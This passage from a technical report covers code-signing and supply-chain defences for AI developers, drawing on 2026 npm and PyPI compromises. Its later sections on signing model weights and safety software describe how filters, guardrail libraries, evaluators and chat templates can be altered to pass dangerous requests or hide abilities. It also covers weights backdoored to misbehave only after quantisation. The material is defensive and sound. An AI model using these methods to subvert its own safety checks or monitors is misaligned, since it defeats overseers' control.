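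These limits help only if the agent can't read the engineer's stronger credentials. An agent with a narrow token can still find the cloud login if it has access to the engineer's home folder, so the agent needs an isolated environment too.

### Who published, and who was in control

Adventures in Nodeland objects that trusted publishing identifies a package's publisher but can't show that the publisher was in control. The Axios attackers had taken over the maintainer's computer and logged-in sessions, so npm couldn't distinguish them from the maintainer. The newsletter argues that trusted publishing would have given their malware a valid certificate of origin.

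That goes a little too far for the Axios case. Trusted publishing identifies a workflow in a repository rather than a person. If Axios had also disallowed ordinary tokens, a thief with a stolen token could not have uploaded a package from the laptop without first changing the repository or the package's settings. Someone in full control of the maintainer's machine might have managed that, but it would have taken longer and left more traces.

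The TanStack attack, nine days after the newsletter appeared, was a better example. Nobody had taken over a maintainer's account, and the infected packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the source and build process that produced a file. A check of origin alone would therefore have passed all of them. DEV Community calls this the first documented case on npm of infected packages with valid attestations.

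Trusted publishing removes stored tokens, which thieves have used repeatedly. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists stolen long-lived credentials as the root cause of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm packages, and as a contributing factor in the Nx theft. Trusted publishing makes those thefts harder, but PyPI's documentation says that it does not show whether the code is safe, so the release itself needs a separate check.

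npm now offers such a check. An owner can restrict a trusted publisher to staging, so that a maintainer has to approve each version, as with a stage-only token. An identity token can't give that approval, and since September 2026 npm has blocked it until a malware scan is complete. Under this setting the TanStack malware could have staged its 84 versions, but none would have reached users without a maintainer's approval. Owners have to check that the restriction is on, because npm set configurations created before 20 May 2026 to publish directly.

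A single maintainer can still approve a bad release, either by mistake or because malware controls what their laptop screen shows. The newsletter proposes that a second maintainer approve each release of the most widely used packages. That would probably have stopped the Axios attack if the second maintainer had used an uninfected machine and checked the package's contents.

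## Storing signing keys and controlling who can sign

An attacker can get an AI developer's signature onto malware by copying the private key and signing on another machine, or by getting the developer's own signing system to sign the malware. Storing the key in hardware prevents copying, but the developer also has to check each signing request to prevent misuse of the system.

### Copying the key and misusing it

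A hardware security module (HSM) generates the key pair internally. A computer that needs a signature sends the HSM a digest and gets the signature back, so the private key never enters that computer's memory, where malware could copy it. Some HSMs are the size of a USB stick, others fill a slot in a server rack, and cloud providers rent access to theirs.

The malware can still request a signature, and the HSM signs any digest that a permitted account sends. A 32-byte SHA-256 digest doesn't show whether the original file was a chat app or an infostealer.

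In 2012, intruders took over an Adobe build server that had permission to request signatures and used it to sign malicious programs. Adobe kept its code-signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), and the intruders never obtained the key. Adobe still had to revoke the certificate, even though it had used the same certificate for genuine products.

HSMs are still worth having. A thief with a copy of the key can sign any number of files in private until someone revokes the certificate or it expires. A thief who can only misuse the HSM has to send every file's digest through the owner's system and loses access once the owner shuts them out. If the system keeps good logs, the owner can also list every file that needs blocking.

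The company should generate the signing key inside the HSM and mark it as non-exportable. If an engineer instead creates the key as a file and imports it later, the old file may survive on a laptop or in a repository's history, where the HSM can't protect it. Many HSMs can issue a key attestation, a statement signed with the manufacturer's key, to prove that the key was generated inside the HSM and is non-exportable. The company also needs a backup in a second HSM with the same protection, in case the first fails.

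### Comparing the places to keep a key

The costs in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can sign with it | Speed and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in a source repository | Anyone who can read the repository, its history or an engineer's copy | Anyone with a copy | Instant and free |
| Secret loaded into a build job | Any code in the job that can read the secret; anyone who can change the job | Anyone with a copy, or anyone who can start the job with their own file | Instant; usually included in the price of the build service |
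| Cloud key service | In normal use, nobody outside the provider | Any account with permission to sign, and any administrator who can grant that permission | Under a second; a few dollars a month per key, plus a small fee per signature |
| The company's own HSM | Nobody, if the key and its backups are non-exportable | Any system with the HSM's login details | Under a second; hundreds of dollars for a small device, tens of thousands for a large one, plus staff |
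| Offline HSM in a safe | Nobody, on the same condition | The people who can open the safe and unlock the device | Hours or days per signature; the device, plus everyone's time |

The infected Axios library ran in OpenAI's Mac signing job, which had a certificate loaded into it. If the key had been in a cloud key service, the malware could not have copied it, though it might have been able to request signatures while it ran.

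The main weakness of a cloud key service is its permissions. An intruder with full administrator rights, such as UNC6426 in the Nx case, could usually grant itself permission to sign with any key in the account. It makes sense to keep signing keys in a separate cloud account that only a few people can administer and no ordinary build job can change.

Speed and cost are rarely good reasons to keep a release key in a file. Signing takes much less time than building an app, and a cloud service charges little for it. An offline HSM is too slow for daily releases but suits a key that the company needs only a few times a year.

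### The CA/Browser Forum's rules

Developers of Windows software can't freely choose where to store their signing keys. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group of certificate issuers and of companies whose software relies on certificates. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) require issuers of publicly trusted code-signing certificates to ensure that the customer generates, stores and uses the private key in certified hardware. This rule has applied since 1 June 2023, and the hardware must meet at least Level 2 of the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or level EAL 4+ of the international Common Criteria.

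The customer can buy an HSM, use a cloud service that keeps the key inside one, or hire an outside signing service. Cloud customers must log every use of the key and every change to its settings. Outside signing services must meet the stricter Level 3 of FIPS 140-2 (or EAL 4+) and require multi-factor login or authentication between servers.

Before June 2023, buyers of an ordinary code-signing certificate only had to promise to protect the key. They could keep it on an uncertified USB stick or SD card, provided they stored the device apart from the signing computer between sessions. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-17* (2022) postponed the change to June 2023 to give everyone affected about a year to prepare.

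The evidence that a customer keeps its signing key in hardware varies in strength. An issuer may accept a key attestation, which is hard to fake, or the customer's own internal IT audit. Anyone assessing a developer should ask which one the developer provided.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), proposed by two people at Microsoft, also cut the maximum validity of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days for those issued from 1 March 2026. Seven issuers voted for it and two abstained. Of the companies whose software checks certificates, only Microsoft voted.

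Older certificates keep their original expiry dates, so one issued at the end of February 2026 can last until May 2029. Any certificate issued before the hardware rule took effect should have expired by the end of August 2026.

If a key theft goes unnoticed, the new certificate limit of about 15 months cuts the longest time the thief can use the key by roughly 60%. This works only if the owner generates a new key at each renewal. If the owner gets a new certificate for the old key, the thief can copy that certificate from any app signed with it and keep signing.

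A signature made before a certificate expires stays valid afterward if the signer added a timestamp, which is a signed statement from a trusted service that the signature existed at a certain time. The Forum requires issuers to run such a service. Timestamps let users keep using old versions of an app, but a thief's timestamped signature on malware also stays valid until somebody revokes the certificate.

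These rules do little to stop misuse. As the CA/Browser Forum notes, a certificate identifies the publisher, not a particular piece of software. The rules require several people to take part when an issuer generates its own keys, but they don't require a second person when a software developer signs a release. They also don't cover the Developer ID certificates that Apple issues for Mac apps, so a developer can keep a Mac signing key in an ordinary file without breaking the rules.

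### Apple's and Google's mobile signing

On iPhones, Apple controls the signature on nearly every app that people install. The developer signs the app with a certificate from Apple and uploads it. After review, Apple signs the copy that the App Store distributes. Someone who steals the developer's key would also need access to the developer's store account, and would have to get the malware through review, to distribute it in the store. Certificates for in-house company apps are more dangerous to lose, because those apps don't go through the store.

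Android has traditionally relied on a key that the developer creates, without a certificate authority. A phone accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed app, or with a newer key authorized with the old one. The key therefore has to last as long as the app. A developer who lost it once had to publish the app again under a new name and ask everyone to switch.

Google now holds this long-lived key for new apps on its Play store. The developer signs each upload with a separate upload key, which Google can replace after a theft. A thief with the upload key still needs access to the Play account. A developer that also offers its Android app outside the store may hold a long-lived key of its own, which needs to be kept in an HSM.

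### How a signing service works

A signing service is a small, separate system that controls the only account allowed to use the key. Build jobs and engineers can't contact the HSM themselves. For the release of a desktop app, it could work like this:

1. The signing job sends a request and identifies itself with a workload identity. The request says where the finished file is and which product and version it belongs to.
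2. The service fetches the file and calculates the digest itself.
3. The service checks the provenance attestation. The attestation needs a valid signature from the build system, the same digest, and the expected repository, branch and workflow.
4. The service applies the company's policy. It might require a passed test run, a clean malware scan, a version number higher than the last one, and a key reserved for this product.
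5. For a public release, the service asks a second person for approval. The approver sees the version, the source commit and the digest, and approves that digest with a touch of a hardware security key.
6. The service sends the digest to the HSM and receives the signature.
7. The service writes the request, the checks, the approver's name and the digest to a log that its own administrators can't edit. It then returns the signature.

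A signing service that skips step 2 and accepts a digest from the build job can't check anything about the file. An attacker could submit the attestation for a genuine file with the digest of a different file and get that digest signed.

Step 3 also isn't enough on its own. SLSA (2026), which publishes a standard for provenance attestations, concluded that valid provenance did not protect users in the TanStack attack. A signing service that also required a passing result from a separate test job would probably not have signed the infected files, because TanStack's tests had failed.

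The approver needs more evidence than a version number. The best evidence is a second build of the same source on an unconnected machine. If the build process is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file, two clean builds have matching digests, and malware in one of them would make the digests differ. For the many apps that don't have reproducible builds yet, the approver can at least confirm that colleagues reviewed the commit and that the build started without a cache. The approver should use a different machine from the one used to request the release, in case that one is infected.

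Manual approval works badly if people have to give it all day. A company that signs 200 test builds a day and two releases a week should require approval only for the releases. It can sign test builds automatically with a separate key that only its own test machines trust.

The service's administrators can bypass these controls if they can change the policy or give another account permission to use the key, so those changes also need a second person's approval. The cloud provider or HSM keeps its own record of each signature. The company should compare that record with the service's log every day, because a signature missing from the log was made by someone who bypassed the service.

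### Requiring more than one person

If a signing service enforces a two-party rule but still uses one key, someone who takes control of the service can sign without any approval. A threshold rule avoids this if several people, called custodians, each have a separate key and the user's machine checks that enough of them have signed. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, any two of the three custodians must sign. Windows and macOS accept an app with one valid signature, so a company can use this kind of threshold rule only where it controls the software that checks signatures, such as its own updater.

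A made-up example shows how much a threshold can help. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance per year of losing control of their key to an attacker, and these thefts are independent. With p for that chance, the probability that an attacker gets at least two of three keys is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.0004 × 0.98 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a single event that compromises all three, such as a bad update to the software they all use, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%, more than nine times as high.

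The next table shows the same illustrative calculation for other rules. The last column is based on a 5% chance that each custodian is unavailable on the day the company needs a signature, perhaps because of illness or a broken device.

| Rule | Yearly chance of compromise, independent thefts | With a 1% shared event | Chance that too few can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 9.8% |
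| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the risk from independent thefts by a factor of about 15, but it barely changes the total risk, because the shared event accounts for almost all of it. The company would gain more by making the custodians less alike. For example, they could use HSMs from different makers, work in different offices and keep their keys off laptops managed by the same administrator. The 2-of-2 rule would fail on about one day in ten, even though it looks safe.

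### Offline root keys and The Update Framework

A key that signs updates every day has to be easy to reach, which also makes it easier to misuse. The Update Framework, a published design for software updaters, therefore divides the work among several keys. The most important keys stay offline and are used mainly to sign the list of working keys that users should trust.

The design has four roles, each of which signs its own small file. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes what each file contains:

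| Role | What its file lists | Where its keys belong | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | With enough keys, full control of the update system |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users may install | Offline | The power to approve malware, although delivering it also takes current snapshot and timestamp files |
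| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Offline if possible | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online, for automatic signing | The power to hide new releases for a while |

The app ships with a copy of the root file. When it looks for an update, it first fetches any newer root files. It then checks the timestamp file, the snapshot file and the targets file in turn, and installs the update only if its size and hash match those listed in the targets file. Each file has an expiry date. An attacker who controls the download server can hold back new files without stealing any key, but only until the old ones expire.

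If a thief steals a targets key, the root custodians meet and sign a new root file that lists a replacement. Users' apps stop trusting the stolen key the next time they check for updates, and the company doesn't have to wait for Apple or a certificate authority.

The root keys can change as well. An app accepts version 2 of the root file only if it is signed by enough of the keys listed in version 1 and enough of those listed in version 2. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, the app checks for two from the first list and three from the second. A laptop that has been switched off for two years can catch up by fetching each version in order.

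This arrangement fails if an attacker obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold. According to The Update Framework, safe recovery is then nearly impossible, and owners should assume that the attacker has already put malware on users' machines.

*Offline Factory TUF Keys*, from Foundries.io, whose software manages connected devices, shows the design in commercial use. Production releases need two signatures. The document recommends keeping the root and targets keys in separate files, so that more administrators can sign releases without having the root key. A customer who loses the targets key can use the root key to make another.

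An AI developer could use this design for a command-line tool or an app that updates itself. The developer would still need ordinary platform signatures, because Windows and macOS don't check these files and the design doesn't protect a user's first download. The developer also has to renew the root file before it expires. Otherwise, updates stop for all users until the custodians can meet.

### Keyless signing with Sigstore

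Sigstore is a free signing system used mainly for open-source packages and containers. Its method is called keyless signing, although it does use a key, which exists only briefly. The process combines the steps in Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and Sigstore's *Security model*:

1. The signing tool generates a key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk.
2. A person logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, or an automated job requests a workload identity token.
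3. The tool sends that token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the name in the token, to prove that it has the private key.
4. Fulcio checks both signatures and creates a certificate for that person or job. It records the certificate in a public transparency log, which nobody can alter without others being able to detect it. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
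5. The tool signs the file. It then sends the signature, the certificate and the file's hash to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed record of the time.

Anyone who verifies the file later checks that the signature matches, that both logs contain their entries, and that the signing took place within those ten minutes. They also have to check that the certificate names the person or job they expected. Anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so a valid signature from an unknown name proves very little.

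The method spread quickly. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures in the 13 months after Sigstore's public release in 2021, and lists PyPI, npm and the Java registry Maven among its adopters. At least one AI company, NVIDIA, uses it too. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says its AICR project records keyless attestations in the public log by default.

Public logs have a drawback for a company with unannounced products, because a certificate can reveal an engineer's email address or the name of a workflow. The company can run its own copy of Fulcio, but it then has to protect that copy and have someone independent monitor its logs. The company still needs conventional certificates for its desktop apps, since Windows and macOS don't accept Sigstore's certificates for signing apps.

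### What is left to steal

With keyless signing, there is no lasting private key for malware to find on a laptop or in a build job. As *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) describes it, the method replaces keys that developers manage with short-lived credentials from outside services. A thief will therefore go after the accounts and jobs that can obtain those credentials, or the services themselves. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out what each theft would allow:

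| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can sign | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One person's account or one job's token | Anything that users trust this person or job to sign | The owner can find the signatures in the public log |
| An identity provider | Anything signed under any of its accounts | The same, but for every customer of that provider |
| Fulcio | Anything, under any name | The log shows the false certificates, and the root custodians can withdraw trust in Fulcio |
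| Enough of Sigstore's root keys | Anything, by replacing Fulcio and the logs | Outsiders may notice, but Sigstore can't recover alone |

Sigstore protects its own root with The Update Framework. Any change requires signatures from three of five offline keys. The keyholders work for different companies and universities in different places, so a single event should be unlikely to affect three of them.

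Thieves will probably prefer the first row, because taking over one account or job is much easier than taking over a certificate authority. Sigstore recommends a second factor on every account used for signing, but it can't detect whether an account has one. A second factor also wouldn't have helped TanStack, whose attackers used the stolen job token both to obtain a certificate from Fulcio and to publish on npm, as SLSA describes.

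The ten-minute limit on certificates prevents a thief from signing more files later without a fresh token, but a file signed within the ten minutes stays valid because the log shows that the certificate was valid at the time. A company that discovers a malicious file signed this way has to add its hash to a blocklist that users' machines check.

Keyless signing therefore needs the same separate jobs and second approvals as signing with an HSM. PyPI's *Security model* similarly warns that attestations don't replace limits on who can start a publishing job.

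The logs help only if someone checks them for misuse. Sigstore doesn't do this for its customers' names, so each owner has to, for example with Sigstore's free rekor-monitor tool. That tool matched only exact names when Sigstore described it, so a company with 50 release workflows would have to list all 50. A search for unfamiliar names would have missed the TanStack attack, because the malicious entries carried the project's real workflow name. A better check compares every log entry with the company's own list of releases and raises an alarm if a file isn't on the list. This check still happens after signing, so users may already be installing the file.

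## Signing and verifying model weights and safety software

A Mac checks an app's signature before its first launch, but a server loads altered model weights without warning unless its operator has set up a check. An AI developer can sign weights with the same hardware and approvals that protect its app-signing keys. It is harder to make every server that runs the model reject files that fail the check. The filters and tests that are supposed to keep a model safe need to be signed and checked too, because somebody can also change those files.

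### Signing a folder of weights

A large model is a folder of weight files and smaller settings files. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, the signing tool hashes every file and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. It then signs the manifest. Without the paths, an attacker could swap two genuine files and every hash would still be in the manifest.

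A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each has 140 GB of weights, which the developer might split into 30 files of about 4.7 GB. A manifest listing each file's path and SHA-256 digest is only a few kilobytes long, since the 30 digests total 960 bytes, and one signature on the manifest covers all 140 GB.

Now suppose an attacker changes one byte in file 17. The user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, which is still valid, and then hashes the 30 files. Twenty-nine digests match. The digest of file 17 does not, so the check fails, and the tool can report which file is wrong. The attacker has several other options, and some of them work against a careless user:

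| What the attacker does next | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrects the digest of file 17 in the manifest | The check fails, because the signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Signs the corrected manifest with a different key | The check fails only if the user specified whose signature to expect |
| Deletes the signature | The model loads unless the server refuses unsigned models |
| Adds a file that the manifest doesn't list | The check fails only if the tool rejects unlisted files |
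| Puts back an older signed version with a known flaw | The check passes unless the user also specified the version |

### The OpenSSF format and its tool

Such manifests had no common format until 2025, when *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced one from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. An OMS signature is a separate file stored beside the model, so the weights don't need repackaging. Its manifest can also cover settings, datasets and the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads.

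The accompanying tool, model-signing, has one command to sign and one to verify. The signer can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore's keyless method. According to its project description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool also works with devices that support PKCS #11, a standard interface to hardware security modules (HSMs), so the signing key can stay in an HSM.

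To verify a keyless signature, the user must enter the signer identity they expect and the login service that confirms it. This addresses the second row of the table, provided the user gets the identity from somewhere other than the page that hosts the model.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, with OMS since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of these models is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that the files came from NVIDIA, which is weaker assurance than a signature from Meta would give.

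NVIDIA also instructs users to download the certificate from NGC, so an attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer can guard against this by saving the certificate, confirming its fingerprint with NVIDIA through another channel, and using the saved copy from then on.

There is little evidence on whether other developers sign their releases. Staff at Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM contributed to OMS, but that doesn't show that these companies sign their own models. There appears to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub for open weights, or anywhere else. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing the whole bundle, including settings, as rare on open hubs.

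Operators probably verify models less often than publishers sign them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) finds real adoption of signing among publishers, but operators still have to enforce signatures by hand when a server downloads a model. Red Hat ships an add-on that checks OMS signatures before a model server starts, but only on servers with a particular label, so a team that forgets the label presumably gets no check.

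### The signed file is often not the file people run

Many people run open models on their own machines in a quantised form, in which each weight uses about 4 bits instead of 16. A third party usually makes the smaller file, and the original developer's signature doesn't match it. The third party can sign its own file, but that signature only identifies who made the file and can't show that it is a faithful copy of the original.

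An outsider can check a converted weight file by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained usable weight files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. By comparison, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt.

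The missing information was mostly small details. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 models, but none of the repositories recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. The compiler matters because some processors round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice, which can change the 4-bit values the converter picks.

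Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they matched one. They matched seven on ordinary Intel-type processors when they added the right compiler setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model but not published. A single setting made the processors they tested produce matching files in the formats that had differed, and it did not measurably affect quality in the one model they checked.

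Only an exact match is good evidence that nobody has tampered with the weights, because a small mismatch that looks like harmless rounding can hide an attack. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an attacker could hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights (some 3 million) among the differences between honest builds. A carefully aimed change passed the statistical test altogether.

An AI developer that releases open weights can spare its users most of this work by making the popular quantised versions itself and signing each one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every conversion or fine-tune needs new hashes and a new signature. The developer should also publish the converter's version, its build settings and the exact calibration file. Liu and Tsai recomputed one calibration file from the same text and got slightly different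 numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

### Download, loading and restart

Checking files when they are downloaded protects against a compromised hub or network. But the files may then sit in the company's own storage for months, and an intruder with a stolen cloud session could alter them there, so the serving machine has to check them again when it loads them.

| When the check runs | What it catches | What can still happen |
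|---|---|---|
| Download from the hub | A copy altered at the hub or on the way | Someone alters the copy in the company's storage |
| Loading onto a serving machine | Changes made in storage | Another program on the machine alters the files after the check |
| Each restart | Changes made on disk since the last check | Someone alters the weights in memory while the model runs |

The best place to verify model weights depends on how they are delivered. Many companies serve models with Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. If the weights are packaged as a container image, Kubernetes can check the image's digest and signature before it starts anything. More often, a small helper program downloads the weights as separate files from cloud storage after those checks have finished. Kliukovkin, a contributor to the Kubernetes model-serving platform KServe, therefore proposes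 that the helper verify the files. KServe's maintainers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

If only the model server crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without running the helper again, and the server reuses whatever is on the disk. Cached container images raise a similar problem. In Kliukovkin's tests, a machine that already had a 140 GB image was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes for a fresh download from storage. The test disk could not have read 140 GB in 11.7 seconds, so a start that fast relies on an earlier check instead of rechecking the whole image.

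Checking the weights at download adds too little time to justify skipping it, provided the machine hashes the data as it arrives. Hashing the 140 GB this way added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything back from disk. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check, which should take about the same time for any size of model. A full check at each restart would have taken roughly 20 minutes on that disk. On a disk that reads 2 GB a second, it would take 70 seconds if several processor cores share the hashing.

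A hash tree can reduce the work of rehashing model weights after a known change. A tool hashes small blocks of the weights, then hashes the digests in groups until one digest remains. An engineer who retrains a few layers then has to rehash only the blocks that contain those layers and the digests above them. A hash tree doesn't help find an unknown change, since the machine still has to read every block.

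### When nobody enforces the check

An attacker who can replace the weights in a storage bucket can also delete the signature beside them. If the server skips the check when the signature is missing, it loads the altered model. Kliukovkin's design prevents the model from starting after any error, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. This lets the same attacker stop the model from starting at all, but that seems better than loading altered weights.

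The design also has a mode that records a warning when a model fails the signature check but still starts the model. This is useful for a few weeks while a company finds out which of its models lack signatures. Kliukovkin warns against counting it as a security control. If a company leaves the mode on indefinitely, models that fail the check will continue to run.

Signing only the weights leaves another gap. Most chat models come with a template, a settings file that wraps the user's message in instructions and markers before the model reads it. Someone who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, and the weight files will still match the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through such files. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole bundle and the server verifies every file in the bundle when it runs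 the model.

### Filters, evaluators and their settings

Tampering with safety software is often harder to notice than tampering with the model, because customers will complain if a model starts to write nonsense but not if a filter lets their request through.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for danger, and the system blocks anything above a threshold of 0.6 stored in a settings file. An attacker could disable most of the filter by changing the threshold to 0.99. If the manifest lists only the classifier's weights, verification would still pass because the weights haven't changed.

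| Component | What the manifest should cover | What an altered version could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Weights, blocking threshold and list of banned topics | Dangerous requests on one topic, or any request that contains a secret phrase |
| Guardrail library (code that checks a model's inputs and outputs) | Code, dependencies and the rules it loads | Checks that always report a pass, or copies of conversations sent to an outsider |
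| Evaluation tool | Test questions, grading code and the digest of the model under test | A dangerous ability reported as absent, or a test run on a tamer model |
| Monitoring | Alert rules and the share of traffic it records | Misuse that never reaches a reviewer |

An altered evaluator may do more harm than an altered filter, because people use the evaluator's results to decide whether to release a model and how strong its filters need to be. Each signed test report should therefore include the digest of the model's manifest, and the release system should reject a model whose digest doesn't match a passing report. This check also prevents a team from testing the 16-bit model and then mistakenly shipping an untested quantised version.

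After checking the filter's signature and before accepting traffic, each server can send the filter a few hundred requests that it must block and a few hundred that it must allow. This test would reveal the changed threshold even if someone with signing rights had approved it, but it wouldn't reveal an exception for a secret phrase. If the filter fails either the signature check or this test, the server should stop taking requests, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the filter by breaking it.

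### Guardrails AI and Mistral AI, May 2026

Two AI projects had to withdraw malicious releases during the wave of attacks that followed the TanStack compromise. One was Guardrails AI, a widely used guardrail library. An attacker published version 0.10.1 on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, according to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). Researchers identified the malicious release within about two hours, and PyPI then blocked the project's downloads.

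The attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token and used it to start automated jobs across several of the project's repositories. This exposed the secrets used for publishing, according to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which draws on a longer notice by the project. Gurucul compared the release with the previous one and found about 15 extra lines in a single file. Those lines ran whenever a program loaded the library on Linux, and they downloaded and started a second program. The attacker could change that second program without publishing another release because it was on the attacker's server.

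Guardrails AI found no requests to its own systems from the malicious version and no sign that anyone had taken user data through those systems. The malware could still have stolen data from users who installed it, since it could send the data straight to the attacker. The project told those users to treat the machine as compromised.

Mistral (2026) reports that the attack began on a developer's device and that the company found no effect on its infrastructure. The attackers published nine infected versions of three npm packages that programmers use to connect to Mistral's models. These versions were available from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7*. Their malicious code failed because it called a file by the wrong name. An infected version of Mistral's Python package, 2.4.6, was on PyPI for roughly three hours. On Linux, it collected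 credentials as soon as a program loaded it.

The Hacker News reported that TeamPCP, the group behind the wider campaign, later offered to sell about 5 GB of what it called Mistral's internal source code for $25,000. Mistral doesn't address the offer in its notice. A developer's laptop could well have held such code even if the company's servers were untouched.

A customer who required provenance attestations would probably have been protected from Mistral's 2.4.6 release, but would still have let in TanStack's infected packages. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that Mistral normally used trusted publishing, but that the upload of 2.4.6 bypassed it and the repository contained no matching tag, commit or release job. Willison's *PyPI now supports digital attestations* explains that GitHub's standard publishing job for PyPI has attached a provenance attestation by default since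 October 2024. If Mistral used that job, its genuine releases had attestations and 2.4.6 presumably had none.

At Guardrails AI, the attacker controlled the project's automated jobs. If the project had kept a signing key among those jobs' secrets, the attacker could have signed the malware too. A separate signing service that required a second person's approval would have been a better defence.

In both cases the known malware stole credentials, and there is no evidence that it tampered with any safety check, although it could have. Code that runs when a program loads a guardrail library can replace the library's functions in memory so that every check returns a pass. The files on disk would look the same, and the filter would seem to the user to be working.

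### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because the signer may never have tested it or may have tested it badly.

The signature also doesn't cover what happened before signing. If someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the developer would hash and sign the resulting weights like any others. *Sentry* (2025) proposes signing datasets as well, which would let a developer confirm that it trained on the files it had approved, but not that those files were harmless.

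Liu and Tsai describe a harder case, in which an attacker prepares 16-bit weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantisation. Every integrity check passes because the original signature is valid, nobody tampers with the conversion and an outsider can reproduce the quantised file exactly. Of the defences described here, only testing the quantised model as well as the original addresses this attack.

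Signatures made with a stolen key also pass these checks. A company that runs other developers' models can limit the damage by keeping its own list of approved manifest digests, so that a person must approve each newly signed model before it can run.

### Checking which weights produced an answer

All these checks end once the weights are loaded into memory. Customers of a hosted model never see the files, and even the developer may want proof that an answer came from the model it approved and was not changed on its way out.

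Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety and security goals. In an update on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The signing has caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. Anthropic has also built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It used to call this project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks several methods could give enough assurance.

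If each system signs the tokens it passes on and the next one checks the signatures, an intruder between the model and the safety filter can't alter an answer unnoticed. An intruder who controls the model server could still load other weights and have their output signed. Verifying the weights is meant to catch this.

Anthropic hasn't explained how its prototype works. One possible method is to rerun a random sample of requests on a trusted machine with the approved weights and compare the answers. If an attacker alters a fraction f of answers and the developer reruns k of them, the chance of picking at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one answer in a thousand is altered, 3,000 reruns give about a 95% chance. If one in a million is altered, the same chance requires about 3 million reruns, so sampling is poor protection against an attacker who targets a single customer. Different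 processors can also round differently, as they do in quantisation, which complicates the comparison.

The announcement is moderate evidence that signing token traffic is practical at a large developer. Anthropic judged its own success, and it hasn't published the cost, the share of traffic the prototype checks, or any test with deliberately swapped weights. The one fault it found suggests that the signatures are being checked, which no one can show for most signed models.

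Customers can't use either check themselves. Anthropic also signs the blocks of reasoning that some of its models return, but only so that its own service can recognise them when a customer sends them back. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes these signatures from provenance that an outsider could verify, which would need further technical standards. For now, customers have to trust the provider about which weights answered a question.

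## Responding when a key or token may have been stolen

After malware runs on a laptop or in a build job, the owner often can't tell whether it copied a particular key. Waiting for proof gives a possible thief more time, but replacing a signing key disrupts users even if nobody took it. OpenAI faced this choice twice within six weeks in 2026, and both times it replaced its certificates.

### March 2026: malicious code in a signing job

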